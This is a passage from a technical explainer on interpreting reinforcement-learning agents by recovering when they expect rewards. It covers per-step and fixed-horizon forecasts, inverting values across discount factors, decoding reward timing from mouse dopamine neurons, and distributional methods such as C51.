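The subtraction only makes sense if all the horizons share a policy, and in this spacecraft experiment they do not. When the agent is learning to act, each horizon has its own best action. In the earlier problem, going left pays 10 at once and going right pays 200 four steps later. Without discounting, the best totals for one to five rewards are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 200. Subtracting neighbours gives a curve of 10, 0, 0, 0, 190, which no policy could produce, because the agent gets either the 10 or the 200. De Asis and colleagues found in 1,000 random grid worlds that the best actions for short horizons differed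 most from those for the longest horizon, so the early part of such a curve is the least trustworthy. The fix is to choose one policy, usually the one the agent follows, and evaluate every horizon under it. The targets of Towers and colleagues do this automatically, since the total determines a′ for all entries.

With a fixed policy and a table of values, learning per-step outputs gives the same results as subtracting neighbouring totals, provided both methods start at zero and use the same data and step size. Subtracting the update for one horizon from the update for the next cancels r and leaves the shifted update. Networks make errors, though, and these affect the two designs differently. If two neighbouring totals are close to 50 and each is independently off by about 0.5, their difference is off by about 0.7, which is large compared with an expected reward of 1. As with dividend strips,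 the problem is that a small quantity is calculated from two large ones. Errors that both totals share cancel, which helps when one network produces all the totals.

Per-step outputs avoid the subtraction, but training them tends to underweight long delays. Each entry includes discounting, so with γ = 0.99, a forecasting error at a delay of 200 steps counts less than 2% as much in the squared loss as the same error at a delay of zero. Training the entries without discounting and multiplying by γᵗ afterwards removes this bias. That seems the better default for reading individual rewards, while fixed-horizon values are more natural for running totals.

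Fixed-horizon values can also be learned with less computation. Learning every horizon up to H takes H updates per step, but an agent that sums n rewards before adding a stored value needs only H/n horizons. For H = 64 and n = 8, De Asis and colleagues' formula gives 15 operations per step instead of 64. The resulting bins are eight steps wide, but bin widths can also vary. Horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 would give nine bins, narrow for the near future and wide for the distant future. As with w, these savings require runs of consecutive steps from the policy under study.

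### Forecasting events as well as rewards

An expected reward of zero might mean that nothing will happen or that a gain and a loss are equally likely. To distinguish these cases, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, also forecast events. They replace the reward with a signal that equals 1 when a given event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the expected signal at a delay of h is the probability that the event happens at that step. To estimate it, they learn the signal's values over fixed horizons under a fixed policy and take the difference between values at adjacent horizons. If every possible event has a known reward, multiplying each event's probability by its reward and summing the results also gives the expected reward at each step.

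Their test case is a simulated taxi that earns a reward of 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. On each move, the taxi has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic, which burns fuel without moving it. They first trained a near-optimal policy, then kept it fixed while they trained forecasts for six events over 30 steps.

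With 10 units of fuel, the forecasts show a pickup most likely after 4 or 5 steps and a drop-off after 9 or 10. They also include some chance of refuelling, because the taxi changes its plan if it hits traffic early on. With 9 units, they show refuelling somewhere in steps 4 to 12, a pickup from about step 18 and a drop-off from about step 23. An ordinary value estimate would show that having 9 units is worth less than having 10, but not that the taxi's plan is quite different.

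This environment is small enough to calculate the true probabilities, so Ruggeri and colleagues could check their forecasts exactly, which Towers and colleagues could not do for Atari. They compared the forecasts with the true probabilities on states from 10,000 episodes and repeated the process ten times. For actions the policy chose, the mean squared errors correspond to typical errors of 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the event, and the largest single errors ranged from 12 to 28 points. For actions the policy did not choose, the typical errors were similar, but the largest ranged from 21 to 78 points.

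Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are reliable. That seems right for the average state, but someone investigating a suspicious action is looking at one state and will usually compare the chosen action with one the policy rejected. The forecast for a rejected action can be off by 78 points.

The errors were also almost always underestimates, because every value starts at zero and each horizon can be learned only after the one below it. Long delays are learned last, so a half-trained forecast fades towards zero there, just like the forecast of an agent with a short planning horizon. Training for longer and checking whether the forecast at long delays grows helps distinguish the two.

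A network can learn per-step forecasts directly from data that another policy generated if it trains on the shifted targets, which need only a single transition and take the rest from the next state's list. Ruggeri and colleagues use subtraction partly because, they argue, one can't learn per-step forecasts directly from such data. That is true of a network that learns from recorded outcomes, since what happens after ten steps depends on all the actions in between.

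### Making the delay an input

Both designs fix the number of outputs in advance. A network could instead take the delay as an input, along with the state and action, and output one number for that delay. Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Models*, built networks of this kind to control simulated robots. Their network also takes a goal g, and predicts how close the robot will be to g after τ steps if it tries to get there. For τ = 0, the target is the negative of the distance to the goal after the next step. For larger τ, it is the network's own best prediction from the next state with τ − 1 steps left. A single recorded transition can train the network for every goal and every number of steps, which makes learning fast.

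These predictions do not form a reward curve, because the robot follows a different policy for each g and τ. The outputs from τ = 0 to τ = 40 would combine forty-one policies, as with the 10 and the 190 above. Producing a reward curve would require keeping the recursion, replacing the distance with the reward, and holding the policy fixed. The network would then have no limit on N and no tail bin. However, it would also output values for delays far longer than any it had trained on, with nothing to mark them as extrapolations, and it might spread a reward that arrives at exactly one step across neighbouring steps.

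The forecast has to account for the delay in some way. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) considers a function that predicts the reward an agent collects on the way from one state to another. If one recorded path reaches the second state in one step and another reaches it in three, the value beyond that state must be multiplied by γ in the first case and γ³ in the second, so no single number is correct for both paths.

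### Errors that grow with delay

In all of these methods, a forecast for forty steps ahead depends on a chain of about forty predictions, each learned from the next. If each prediction adds 0.01 of upward error, the forty-step forecast is too high by 0.4, which is larger than many of the expected rewards it estimates.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) shows such a build-up of error in ordinary value estimates. The task is a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. One DQN learned from the value one step later. Another learned from the value 64 steps later, so its chain of predictions was 64 times shorter. Both fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the truth, and their error grew with distance from the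 end of the lock. Bigger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

A low training loss does not show that the far end of a reward curve is right. For a fixed policy, an easy but slow way to check is to run the agent and compare the curve with the rewards that actually arrive. Wider bins also make sense at long delays, where the chain of forecasts is longest and exact timing usually matters least.

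Models that predict future states have the same weakness. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) notes that training them on their own predictions can make them unstable and increasingly inaccurate over long horizons. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) try to limit this problem by making long predictions agree with short ones. They train a model to predict where a robot will be at a random future time, and a setting that works like γ controls how far ahead that time is on average. For some of the training data, the model predicts where the robot will be after a shorter time, then predicts onwards from there. They restrict this to between an eighth and a quarter of each batch because it trains the model on its own errors.

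At γ = 0.995, or an average of 200 steps ahead, the extra training brought predicted positions closer to real ones in every task Farebrother and colleagues report. The improvement was 28% for a four-legged robot in the largest maze, where fewer predictions passed through walls, but only 2 to 8% for a robot arm moving cubes. Success at the tasks rose by an average of just 5% in relative terms. The researchers explain that their planner looked only 50 to 100 steps ahead, where the model was already accurate enough to rank the options.

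Forecasts can also become more consistent with each other without becoming more accurate. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) used a penalty that reduced the disagreement between direct forecasts and those made by chaining shorter forecasts together. At 16 steps, the direct forecast's error score went from 0.5451 to 0.5444, a change well within the noise. A perfect forecaster would have scored 0.5419, so there was little room to improve. Such a penalty is worth trying on a reward curve at long delays, but a self-consistent curve still needs to be checked against real rewards.

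### Which agent the curve describes

The students in the Atari tests are new agents that scored 3%, 9% and 13% more than their teachers, so they played somewhat differently and collected their rewards at different times. If the teacher is the system in use, its operator may not be able to judge its planning horizon from the student's curve.

The teacher's value estimates can't show which future it expects, because many different futures give the same value, as with the drone's 3.26. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that for this reason one cannot in general recover an agent's expected future from its values after training.

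Yau and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the agent's expectations during training. Alongside its table of values, the agent keeps a table of its expected discounted visits to each future state, and updates both from the same experience in the same way. If both tables start at zero, multiplying expected visits by rewards gives exactly the agent's value after every update. The same argument works for a reward curve, because the targets for the separate entries and the tail bin add up to r plus γ times the next total, which is the ordinary value target. An agent that stores its values in a table could therefore keep a reward curve from the start of training without changing its behaviour, and the curve would describe that agent's own expectations. The guarantee fails for neural networks, which start from random weights, but Yau and colleagues still found the method informative for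 them.

If an agent has already finished training, it is safer to leave it unchanged and fit a separate forecaster to its behaviour, as Ruggeri and colleagues did. This takes extra experience (they used ten times as many steps for the forecasts as for the policy), but it ensures that the curve describes the original agent's behaviour. With a good simulator, one can skip training the forecaster and simulate the future from each action instead. *TalkToAgent* (2025) splits value estimates by time in this way to avoid retraining. However, it follows only the most probable future, and Ruggeri and colleagues object that a single path can miss much of what might happen. In their taxi example, the most probable future never includes traffic, so simulating only that future would hide the risk of running out of fuel. Averaging over many simulated runs would reveal that risk.

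But a forecaster fitted from outside learns to predict what will happen, which may differ from what the agent expects. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past games. It stopped taking cards too early because it had learned to overestimate its risk of going bust. A forecaster fitted to this player's games would predict the true risk and miss the mistaken belief that made the player cautious. For the same reason, how far ahead an outside forecaster can predict doesn't show how far ahead the agent can. With enough data, the forecaster might predict rewards 200 steps ahead for an agent whose own critic is useless beyond 20.

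A student's or forecaster's agreement with the original agent justifies applying its curve to that agent, and average scores are weak evidence of this agreement. The new network's totals should match the original value estimates for each action in the situations under study, including the actions the agent rejected. A student should also choose the same actions as the agent in those situations. Because many different curves can have the same total, it helps to train several students from different random starts. If their totals agree but their timing differs, the timing did not come from the teacher.

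A compromise is to freeze the original network and train only a new set of outputs on top of its internal layers. If these outputs predict a reward thirty steps away more accurately than the same outputs on top of an untrained network, the original agent's layers already contained information about that reward. The agent may not have used that information when it chose its action.

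## Recovering reward timing from several discount factors

Some agents learn value estimates at several discount factors, and the differences between these estimates depend on when rewards are due. A reward due now adds the same amount to every estimate, but one due in fifty steps adds 61% of its size at γ = 0.99 and only 0.5% at γ = 0.9. One can therefore try to work backwards from the values to the reward at each delay, without training an output for every delay. This calculation is exact in theory, but in practice small errors in the values can make the recovered reward curve unrecognizable.

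### Values as weighted sums of the same rewards

For one state and one policy, write r = (r₀, r₁, r₂, …) for the undiscounted reward curve and V = (V₁, …, Vₙ) for the values at discount factors γ₁ to γₙ. Then

V = Γr

where row i of the matrix Γ is (1, γᵢ, γᵢ², …). As with the bond matrix, the analyst solves for the unknown vector, here r.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* that value as a function of γ is the z-transform of the reward curve, with z = 1/γ. The z-transform is a standard engineering tool and the discrete-time version of the Laplace transform, which weights a function of time by exponential decay and totals the result, for every decay rate. The z-transform has an inverse, so the values at all discount factors between 0 and 1 determine the reward at every delay.

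Writing the value as a power series makes this easier to see:

V(γ) = r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …

At γ = 0, the series equals r₀ and its slope is r₁. In general, rₜ is the t-th derivative at γ = 0 divided by t!. If all the reward arrives within T steps, the series is a polynomial, and exact values at any T + 1 different discount factors determine it. But finding the reward at step 20 from derivatives takes twenty differentiations, and each one magnifies any errors in the values.

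### One reward or two

Suppose an agent expects a single reward of 10 at step 20. Its value is 10 × 0.9²⁰ = 1.216 at γ = 0.9 and 10 × 0.99²⁰ = 8.179 at γ = 0.99. An analyst who knows that only one reward is coming can recover its timing from the ratio of the two values, because the size of the reward cancels:

8.179/1.216 = (0.99/0.9)ᵗ = 1.1ᵗ

This gives t = 20, and dividing 8.179 by 0.99²⁰ gives back the 10.

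If the value at γ = 0.99 is 10% too high, the ratio is too large by a factor of 1.1, which moves the estimated reward time by exactly one step and gives a reward of 11.1 at step 21. The timing error is larger when the discount factors are closer together. With 0.98 and 0.99, the same 10% error moves the estimate by more than nine steps.

The assumption of a single reward matters much more. A reward of 3.15 at step 10 and another of 7.97 at step 40 give the same two values, apart from rounding. The analyst would report a reward at step 20, although the agent expects none at that step. A third discount factor would expose this mistake, since at γ = 0.95 the single reward is worth 3.58 and the pair is worth 2.91. But other combinations of rewards would match all three values.

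### Why distant rewards blur

Adding more discount factors has limited benefit because neighbouring rows of Γ are nearly alike. The table shows how hard it can be to tell reward schedules apart by their values. It compares one reward of 10 with two rewards of 5, one earlier and one later by the same amount. The last column gives the largest difference in value between the two schedules at any discount factor from 0 to 1.

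| One reward of 10 | Two rewards of 5 | Largest difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | Steps 3 and 5 | 0.173 |
| Step 40 | Steps 39 and 41 | 0.0017 |
| Step 40 | Steps 30 and 50 | 0.173 |

At a delay of 4, splitting the reward between one step earlier and one step later changes some of the values noticeably. At a delay of 40, the largest change is only 0.0017, in a value of about 1.35, and learned value estimates are rarely that accurate. The reward must be split by ten steps each way at this delay to produce as large a change as the one-step split does at a delay of 4, so the smallest timing difference that can be recovered grows in proportion to the delay.

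Because of this limit, solving V = Γr exactly would fill the curve with detail that comes from errors. The usual remedy starts with singular value decomposition, which splits Γ into patterns. Each pattern is a shape over future delays, and its strength, σ, measures how much the values change when that shape is added to the reward curve. σ is large for broad shapes and tiny for shapes that alternate quickly between high and low. The exact solution divides by σ, so an error of 0.01 in a pattern with σ = 0.001 becomes an error of 10 in the curve.

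Regularised inversion holds back the weak patterns. Masset and colleagues use a version that looks for the r that minimises

‖Γr − V‖² + α²‖r‖²

The method minimises the sum of the squared mismatch with the values and a penalty on large rewards. The solution multiplies the exact answer for each pattern by σ²/(σ² + α²), where σ is the pattern's strength. The value α = 2 was chosen by looking for the point where the strengths became negligible. A pattern with σ = 10 then keeps 96% of its exact size, while one with σ = 0.1 keeps 0.25%. This makes the solution more stable but loses detail, as smoothing methods for bond curves also do.

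The lost detail can be most of the picture. Every curve that this method produces is a weighted sum of the rows of Γ, so with two discount factors it must be a mixture of two exponential curves. As α shrinks to zero, the curve for the values 1.216 and 8.179 becomes

rₜ = 0.177 × 0.99ᵗ − 0.077 × 0.9ᵗ

This curve fits both values, apart from rounding. It is a low hump that peaks at 0.14 around step 16 and fades over hundreds of steps, with rewards totaling about 17 points. The true curve is a spike of 10 at step 20. The analyst recovered that spike with the single-reward calculation only by assuming there was a single reward.

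If new outputs can be trained on an agent, forecasting each step directly is therefore usually better than adding discount factors and inverting. Inversion makes more sense for an agent that already learns values at several discount factors. It also needs no tail bin, since every value includes rewards at all delays, though the far end of the recovered curve will be imprecise.

### All the values need the same policy

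V = Γr contains only one reward curve, so all the values must come from the same future behaviour. This condition fails if each value is calculated using the best action for its own discount factor. For example, an agent might choose between going left for 10 points immediately and going right for 200 points four steps later. Going left is best at γ = 0.3, with a value of 10, because the 200 points are discounted to 1.62. At γ = 0.9, they are discounted only to 131.2, so going right is best. The two-value calculation would combine 10 and 131.2 into a single reward of 168 after 2.3 steps, which neither route provides. As with fixed-horizon values, evaluating a single policy throughout avoids this problem.

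Recovering reward timing requires values that describe the same policy at every discount factor. Whether an existing agent's values do so depends on how its designers trained it. In ordinary Q-learning, each update assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest value. If an agent learns values this way for ten discount factors, the highest-valued action can differ between them, and the values can then describe ten different policies. To recover reward timing, every update has to use the next action of the policy under study, whatever the discount factor.

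### Averaging values to discount differently

Fedus and colleagues learned values under many discount factors for a different purpose, to model hyperbolic discounting. People and animals often discount this way, weighting a reward after delay t by 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Someone might take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. An agent with a single γ never makes this switch, because each extra day multiplies the weight by the same factor.

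The switch can be reasonable if the person doesn't know how risky it is to wait. A known, constant risk of losing the reward leads to exponential discounting. If the risk is constant but unknown, a reward lasting 365 days suggests that the risk is low, so one more day matters less. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that an exponential distribution over the possible risks gives exactly the hyperbolic formula.

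Temporal-difference learning does not work directly with hyperbolic weights, but a mixture of exponential ones can reproduce them. For k = 1,

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

so the hyperbolic value is the area under the graph of value against γ. Fedus and colleagues approximate the area with a finite set of discount factors, and use a weighted version for other values of k.

Errors in the values affect this calculation much less than they affect inversion. It averages the values with positive weights, so their errors don't grow, while inversion amplifies errors by subtracting nearly equal values from one another. But averaging also gives nearly equal results for reward sequences that inversion struggles to tell apart. At k = 1, for example, the single reward of 10 at step 20 has a hyperbolic value of 0.476, and the pair at steps 10 and 40 has a value of 0.481.

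Fedus and colleagues tested the approximation in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and pays i points at the end, and each episode has a hidden risk of dying at every step. When k matched the true spread of risks, the average squared error in the path values was 0.002. Doubling k from that value raised the error to 0.493, and halving it raised the error to 0.814. The single discount factors they tried had errors of 0.566 or more.

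They then added ten discount factors, up to 0.99, to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The agent that acted on hyperbolic values beat ordinary Rainbow in 14 of 19 Atari games. But an agent that learned the same ten sets of values and acted on only one set did nearly as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from what the network learns while predicting the extra values, rather than from discounting delayed rewards differently.

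Inverting those ten values would be risky. The paper's theory assumes they all follow the same policy, but Fedus and colleagues do not specify which next action each set of values assumes during training. Anyone who wanted a reward curve from such an agent would have to check the code.

### Separating a value by timescale

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, learn the differences between values at neighbouring discount factors. Their method, TD(Δ), puts the discount factors in increasing order and defines

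W₀ = V₀ and W_z = V_z − V_{z−1}

where V_z is the value at discount factor γ_z. The components add up to the value at the largest discount factor. Each one also has its own temporal-difference target:

W_z(s) → (γ_z − γ_{z−1})V_{z−1}(s′) + γ_zW_z(s′)

Only the target for W₀ includes the actual reward. Every other component uses the value at the next shorter timescale as its reward. One policy chooses all the actions and every component evaluates that policy, which meets the condition for inversion. *Composite Q-learning* (2019) extends the method to learning from another policy's data, again with a single policy network for all the timescales.

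Romoff and colleagues suggest that looking at the components could show how long a policy must run before it reaches a region rich in rewards. The two schedules from earlier give an idea of how precise this would be. These are their components when each discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), is twice the one before:

| Discount factor | Discount horizon (steps) | 10 at step 20 | 3.15 at step 10 and 7.97 at step 40 |
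|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.84 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | 1.58 | 1.09 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 2.53 | 2.00 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 2.26 | 2.47 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.50 | 2.05 |

A single reward spreads over five components. The pair of rewards also produces one hump, wider and slightly later, with no dip to suggest two separate rewards. So although the components can help to tell a near reward from a distant one, they are not time bins, and treating the row for 25 steps as "reward due in about 25 steps" will often be wrong.

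The paper illustrates the components with a single episode from each of two Atari games. The component with the longest timescale started to fall well before the agent lost a life, while the short-timescale components kept following immediate events. This is encouraging, but Romoff and colleagues did not compare the components with the measured timing of rewards.

Romoff and colleagues mainly wanted faster learning, and tested for it in nine difficult Atari games with ten training runs each, using PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside a critic. In Hero, where rewards are frequent, the better-behaved of their two versions scored 29,014 on average, against 21,038 for ordinary PPO. In Zaxxon, where rewards are rare, it scored 3,291 against 7,366. They attributed the lower scores to a bias towards short-term reward, because errors at short timescales feed into the longer ones.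 Raising the shortest horizon removed most of the gap.

Adding TD(Δ) to an agent to interpret it can change what the agent learns, because TD(Δ) splits the value estimate into components that are learned separately. Romoff and colleagues prove that the split makes no difference for linear value functions when the components start from the same total as the unsplit estimate, share one learning rate and have matching settings for how far each update looks ahead. Neural networks with adaptive learning rates do not meet those conditions.

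### Timelines that get coarser with delay

Since resolution gets coarser in proportion to delay, giving every time step its own entry is wasteful. If each entry is 20% later than the one before, 39 entries cover delays from 1 to 1,000. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues, 2018) proposes a timeline with this kind of logarithmic spacing, based on how the brain seems to record the recent past.

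The model contains a bank of units that respond to an event and then decay, each at its own rate s. Together, their activities form the Laplace transform of the recent past. A second layer approximately inverts the transform by comparing units with similar decay rates. Each unit in this layer responds most strongly at a particular time after the event. When a reward arrives, the model links it to this record of the past. The next time the same event occurs, the links give the expected reward at every delay in a single operation, whereas a model that simulates the future would have to work through it step by step.

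The inversion uses a formula that Emil Post published in 1930, which takes the k-th derivative with respect to s. A unit tuned to a delay of τ responds to an event t ago in proportion to

(t/τ)ᵏe^(−kt/τ)

The standard deviation of this response is τ√(k + 1)/k. With k = 8, it is three-eighths of the delay, or 3 steps at a delay of 8 and 30 steps at a delay of 80. Reducing it to a tenth of the delay would take roughly the hundredth derivative. Masset and colleagues chose regularised inversion over Post's formula because high derivatives are unreliable unless the discount factors are very closely spaced.

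Because the blur is proportional to the delay, making every delay in the environment four times longer stretches the predicted curves by exactly four and leaves the model's choices unchanged. An agent with a fixed γ might choose differently. The agent can also use the timeline to apply a deadline after learning. Tiganj and colleagues give the example of choosing lunch before catching a train, where the best option may depend on whether there are fifteen minutes to spare or an hour. A project page from Indiana University describes agents that play simple games using a similar timeline, with finer resolution for the near future, and that can adjust to a new deadline without relearning the task.

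Tiganj and colleagues build their timeline from links between cues and later events instead of temporal-difference learning, so the agent has to experience the whole sequence from cue to reward and have a memory that lasts that long. They accept that this may be much slower than temporal-difference learning in environments where the latter works well. They demonstrate it only on small simulated examples in which the agent's actions don't change what it learns to predict, and they leave learning a policy at the same time to later work. If the policy changes during learning, the timeline will average over old and new behaviour.

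### Decoding reward times in artificial agents

Masset and colleagues tested whether values at several discount factors reveal reward times, using tasks where the experimenter knows the right answer. Their simplest environment is a track of 15 states with one reward. In each episode, the agent learned the value of the starting cue with discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A small neural network, the decoder, then used these values to answer a question about the reward. The decoder trained over 2,000 episodes, and random variation in the learning process stopped it from memorising exact values.

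There were four questions:

- when the reward would arrive, whatever its size
- what the cue was worth under hyperbolic discounting
- when the reward would arrive, if the agent had not finished learning the values
- what the cue was really worth, if the agent had made only one pass along a track with small random rewards at every state

Decoders with three discount factors did better than those with one. In a variant where the three values influenced one another slightly during learning, accuracy was 82% on the first question and 92 to 94% on the others. When the track had two rewards, five discount factors gave more accurate answers than three.

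These results provide little evidence of how well inversion itself works. Masset and colleagues used a trained decoder partly because the linear inverse was too sensitive to noise and performed poorly on these tasks. The decoder could also learn the rules of the environment, such as that there was always exactly one reward, between steps 1 and 15. An analyst looking at an unfamiliar agent usually lacks that information, and without it the values 1.216 and 8.179 have many possible explanations.

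Suppose the timing of rewards is fixed, all rewards are positive, and the values at every discount factor have the same starting point, learning rate and experience. Masset and colleagues prove that a half-trained value is then a sum of terms γᵗ, each multiplied by a factor that does not depend on γ. An exact inverse would therefore put the rewards at the right delays even before learning finishes. It could still get their sizes wrong, because the factors depend on the delay and on how often the agent has travelled the track.

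Masset and colleagues also trained a DQN to land a simulated spacecraft while learning values for 25 extra discount factors between 0.6 and 0.99. The agent acted only on the values for γ = 0.99, and it learned the extra values for that same policy. Near the landing site, values with lower discount factors ranked states by their true long-term value more accurately than those with γ = 0.99. Far from the site, higher discount factors did better. Errors in an agent's values can therefore depend on both the discount factor and the state, which an inversion with one fixed α does not account for. They did not try to recover a reward curve from this agent.

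### Decoding reward times from mouse neurons

The most thorough test of inversion so far comes from mice. Dopamine neurons seem to signal the error in a value prediction, much like the bracketed term in the temporal-difference update. If different neurons use different discount factors, their responses to a cue should reveal when the reward will arrive.

Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) had already found evidence that the timescales differ. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, they measured dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions. Signals in the dorsolateral part fitted a short time horizon, and those in the ventral part fitted a long one. In their neural-network model, the values with the longest horizon were also the slowest to learn which cues predicted reward. If an artificial agent's values also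 learn at different speeds, the result about half-trained values no longer applies.

Masset and colleagues analysed recordings from eight mice. Each trial had one of four odours, which told the mouse that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. No water arrives with the odour itself, and the mouse's expectation just beforehand is the same on every trial. The size of a neuron's response should therefore depend on the discounted value of the coming water. For each neuron, they fitted

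response = b + aγᵗ

where t is the delay in seconds, b is the neuron's baseline and a is its gain. They recorded 78 dopamine neurons and analysed 50, leaving out those that fired too little or whose responses the fitted curve failed to predict on other trials. This selection favours the model somewhat.

The discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. An exponential curve fitted the neurons better than a hyperbolic one, so hyperbolic discounting in a whole animal could come from a mixture of neurons that each discount exponentially, as in the formula Fedus and colleagues use. At the average discount factor, water due in 9.375 seconds keeps 0.4% of its weight. At 0.77, one standard deviation above the average, it keeps about 9%. Information about the longest delay must therefore come mostly from the neurons with the highest discount factors.

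To decode the delays, Masset and colleagues estimated each neuron's discount factor from half of the trials and took its cue responses from the other half. They used these to build Γ and V, with one column of Γ for each tenth of a second up to 12 seconds, and applied regularised inversion. They then set negative entries to zero and scaled the rest to sum to one, repeating the whole procedure for 200 random splits of the trials.

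The decoded times closely matched the true delays, although the experimenters never trained a decoder on the right answers. Two comparisons help to show where the information came from:

| Delay | Better than shuffled neurons? | Better than a single discount factor? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | Yes | No |
| 1.5 s | Yes | Yes |
| 3.75 s | Yes | Yes |
| 9.375 s | Yes | Yes |

Decoding failed when the responses were shuffled so that each was paired with another neuron's discount factor, so it depended on the correct pairing. The single-discount model used the average discount factor for all the neurons. It assumed that the size of the reward was known and estimated the delay separately from each response.

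At 0.6 seconds, the one-tailed test for an advantage over the single-discount model gave P = 1, so the single-discount model was, if anything, more accurate. This is probably because nearly all the neurons respond strongly to such a short delay, so their differences add little information, while the inversion still blurs the estimate. At 3.75 seconds, the advantage was modest (P = 0.0135). Some of the other P-values were below 10⁻²⁰, but they come from comparing 200 splits of the same recordings, so they provide little evidence about what results a new group of mice would give.

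Decoding from simulated neurons with the same number of trials was similar in quality, which suggests that much of the remaining blur came from limited data. Decoding also worked in each of the two mice with enough neurons to analyse separately, though less accurately.

The test was easy in some ways because each cue predicted one reward, always of the same kind, at one of four well-separated delays. Setting negative entries to zero was harmless because water is never a penalty, but in an artificial agent it would delete any expected penalties. Scaling the entries to add up to one also removes information about the reward's size, so the result is a distribution of reward times rather than a full reward curve.

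The same mice and five others also did a second task, in which they watched a virtual corridor move past and received water at the end. As the reward approached, activity rose in many neurons, but in others it fell, or fell and then rose. Masset and colleagues could explain these differences by giving each neuron its own discount factor. For the 43 neurons that they recorded in both tasks, the discount factors from the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.45. Discount factors from the corridor task also decoded the odour delays better than shuffled ones did, except at 0.6 seconds. A neuron's discount factor seems to be partly stable, but with a correlation of 0.45 it could still change a lot between tasks.

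The corridor model assumes that all the neurons share one value function, but decoding the odours requires each neuron to have its own. To reconcile the two, Masset and colleagues simulated values that each learn partly from the average of all the others. With 10% sharing, the simulation reproduced the varied activity and still allowed decoding. Complete sharing removed both the differences between discount factors and the timing information. An artificial agent whose values all learn from one common estimate of the next state would lose it in the same way.

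Masset and colleagues also tested whether neurons' discount factors matched the mice's behaviour. They fitted a discount factor to how much the mice licked just after each odour, and compared it with those of the neurons recorded at the same time. In the two mice with enough neurons, the correlations were −0.29 and −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. On trials with more licking, the neurons' discount factors were slightly higher (by 0.086) in one of these mice and no different in the other. In the corridor, licking was also unrelated to the neurons' discount factors. The mice had clearly learned the delays, since they started licking later when the odour predicted a longer wait, but the experiments did not test whether they used the timing information in these neurons to time their licking.

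## Adding the spread of outcomes

A reward curve contains only averages, and different futures can have the same average. An expected reward of 0.1 at step 50 could mean a guaranteed reward of 0.1 or a 1-in-100 chance of 10. An agent that maximises its average reward treats the two alike, but a supervisor deciding whether to allow the action may not. The rare reward is also much harder to check. One run shows whether the guaranteed reward arrives, while estimating the average of the rare one to within 0.02 (one standard error) takes about 2,500 runs.

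Uncertain timing causes a similar confusion. Suppose an agent will receive one prize of 10, equally likely to arrive at any of the next ten steps. Its undiscounted reward curve is 1 at each of those steps, the same as for an agent that earns a steady 1 per step. A lottery with a separate 10% chance of winning 10 at each step also has this curve.

| Future | Average at each step | Possible rewards at each step | Undiscounted total |
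|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pay | 1 | Always 1 | Always 10 |
| One prize, random date | 1 | 10 (10% chance) or 0 | Always 10 |
| Lottery at every step | 1 | 10 (10% chance) or 0 | 0 (35%), 10 (39%), 20 or more (26%) |

Telling the three futures apart requires both distributions, because the distribution of the total separates only the lottery from the other two, and the distribution at each step separates only steady pay.

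### The distribution of the total

Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of the return, which is the discounted total reward from a single run. Write Z(s, a) for the return after action a in state s. As *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out, the mean of Z is the ordinary value Q(s, a), and Z obeys a distributional version of the Bellman equation:

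Z(s, a) =ᴰ r + γZ(s′, a′)

The sign =ᴰ means the two sides have the same distribution. The reward r and the next state s′ can both be random, and a′ is the action with the highest average return in s′.

Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced the first well-known method, C51, in 2017. It uses a fixed grid of possible returns, and the network outputs a probability for each. *Plasticine* (2025) gives the grid points as

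zᵢ = V_min + (i − 1)Δz, with Δz = (V_max − V_min)/(N − 1)

and C51 takes its name from N = 51.

Suppose γ = 0.95 and the grid is a coarse one, the whole numbers from 0 to 10. If an action brings no reward now and leads to a state where the return is certain to be 10, the action's return should be 9.5, which is not on the grid. *Stop Regressing* (2024) points out that every update shifts and scales the grid points like this, so C51 needs a projection step to put the probability back on the grid. The projection splits the probability between the two nearest points, here half to 9 and half to 10. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the network's probabilities and these targets.

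The mean is still 9.5, but a guaranteed outcome now looks uncertain, and each further step back from the reward adds a little more false spread. A finer grid reduces this effect. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) proved that methods of this type converge when they learn from samples, but anyone reading risk from a C51 agent should still check how much of the spread comes from the grid.

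C51 also needs a suitable range. According to *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it usually takes many grid points, and often a new range for tasks with larger or smaller rewards, which is why later methods turned to quantiles. Quantile regression fixes the probabilities and learns the returns that go with them. For example, the 0.9 quantile is the return that 90% of runs fall below. To learn the quantile at level τ, the agent compares its estimate θ with a sampled target, which is r plus γ times a randomly chosen quantile from the next state. It makes the update

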